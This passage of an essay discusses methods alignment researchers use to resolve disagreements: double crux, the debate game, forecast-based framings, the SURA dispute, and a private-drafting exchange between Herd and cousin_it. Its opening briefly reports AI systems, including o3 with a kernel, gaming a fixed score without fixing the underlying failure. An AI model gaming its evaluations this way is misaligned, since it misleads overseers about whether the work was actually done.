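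The researchers are AI systems, and a system that tries many methods against a fixed score may find one that scores well without fixing the failure, as o3 did with its kernel. Someone would therefore have to check the winning methods by hand or test them on failures the system had not seen.

### Structured debates

Several people have suggested changing how researchers argue. no77e, in *no77e's shortform*, thought it a waste that nobody had systematically used double crux in the conversations between Ngo, Yudkowsky and others. In a double crux, two people look for and discuss a smaller claim on which they disagree, chosen so that either of them would change their mind about the larger question if they were wrong about the smaller claim. no77e believed the conversations could have ended with a short, precise account of where the participants disagreed and why.

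The double crux method would probably have saved Ngo and Yudkowsky some time. They compared their expectations about how far Transformer-XL could go beyond its training, but the answer would not have changed either man's view of the danger, so it was not a crux. A better candidate was whether an AI can do most of the work of alignment research before it becomes able to take over. Ngo's hopes depended on this, and Yudkowsky would have had to rethink a good deal if he had come to believe it. Double crux can show people which claim to test, but nobody could safely test this one in advance.

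no77e also suggested that alignment researchers themselves play the debate game that Christiano helped to design for AI systems. The game relies on each side being able to break the dispute into smaller and smaller claims, until one is simple enough for the judge to check. An argument about whether a model's written reasoning predicts its behaviour could end in such a claim. An argument about superintelligence may end in another claim about superintelligence, and the judge would then be choosing the more persuasive speaker.

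A simpler step is to restate a dispute in terms of the forecasts behind it. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* does this for a dispute over the race to superintelligence. Plan 1 is to try to stop the race through an international agreement and build an aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to try to make the transition to superintelligence go well even if the race continues. People who expect superintelligence to end in catastrophe under roughly present conditions are more likely to work on Plan 1, while Plan 2 appeals more to people who think a little effort on safety would probably be enough. If the two sides describe their disagreement this way, they can discuss what would change their forecasts, which is harder when each regards the other as reckless or naive.

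The writer Scott Alexander argued against a strategy he called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", in which companies, countries and employees who take alignment seriously stop building AI whatever their rivals do. According to thezvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. Without one, he thinks, much of humanity's chance would depend on people inside the leading companies who care about alignment, and under SURA those people would have resigned.

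thezvi answers that anyone who is helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He also finds much of Alexander's reasoning poor by Alexander's own standards. Yet he concedes that their practical differences are smaller than they may seem, since Alexander still supports campaigning for a global pause. He did try to state Alexander's case in a way that Alexander would accept, before giving his own. But by then Alexander had published his argument, and thezvi's title told readers that it was deeply confused, so neither had much room to revise his position quietly.

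In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Herd and cousin_it discuss whether people who hope to reduce the risks of AI should put more money and effort into alignment or into slowing AI down. Each wrote a statement and sent it privately to the other. They then revised their statements in response to each other until both agreed to stop, and published the final pair on LessWrong in November 2026. They report that each convinced the other on many points and that their positions "converged a lot".

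This is the clearest case of researchers and writers in this field moving towards each other's views. The privacy may have helped, because people defend what they have already posted in a public thread but can revise a private draft without retracting anything. The procedure also makes each person keep answering the strongest current version of the other's case instead of arguments the other has dropped.

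However, the same two people had earlier used the same procedure on the question of how risky it would be to make powerful AI obey one person or a few, and had not converged in this way. So the procedure alone isn't enough to produce agreement. The later question may have been easier to agree on because it is about dividing a budget. If a tenth of the money now goes to slowing AI down, someone who thinks the right share is 30% and someone who thinks it is 60% can agree that the share should rise, even if they disagree about how dangerous AI is or how hard alignment will be. That kind of partial agreement is harder to reach on whether an AI should obey a few people.

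Herd and cousin_it published only their final statements, so readers can't see which arguments moved them. They were also volunteers who wanted to understand each other, and they reported their own success. A group testing the procedure could ask participants to record at the start what they believe and what would change their minds, then publish their drafts afterwards. Other people could then check whether the participants had changed their minds about the facts or had only agreed on a compromise.
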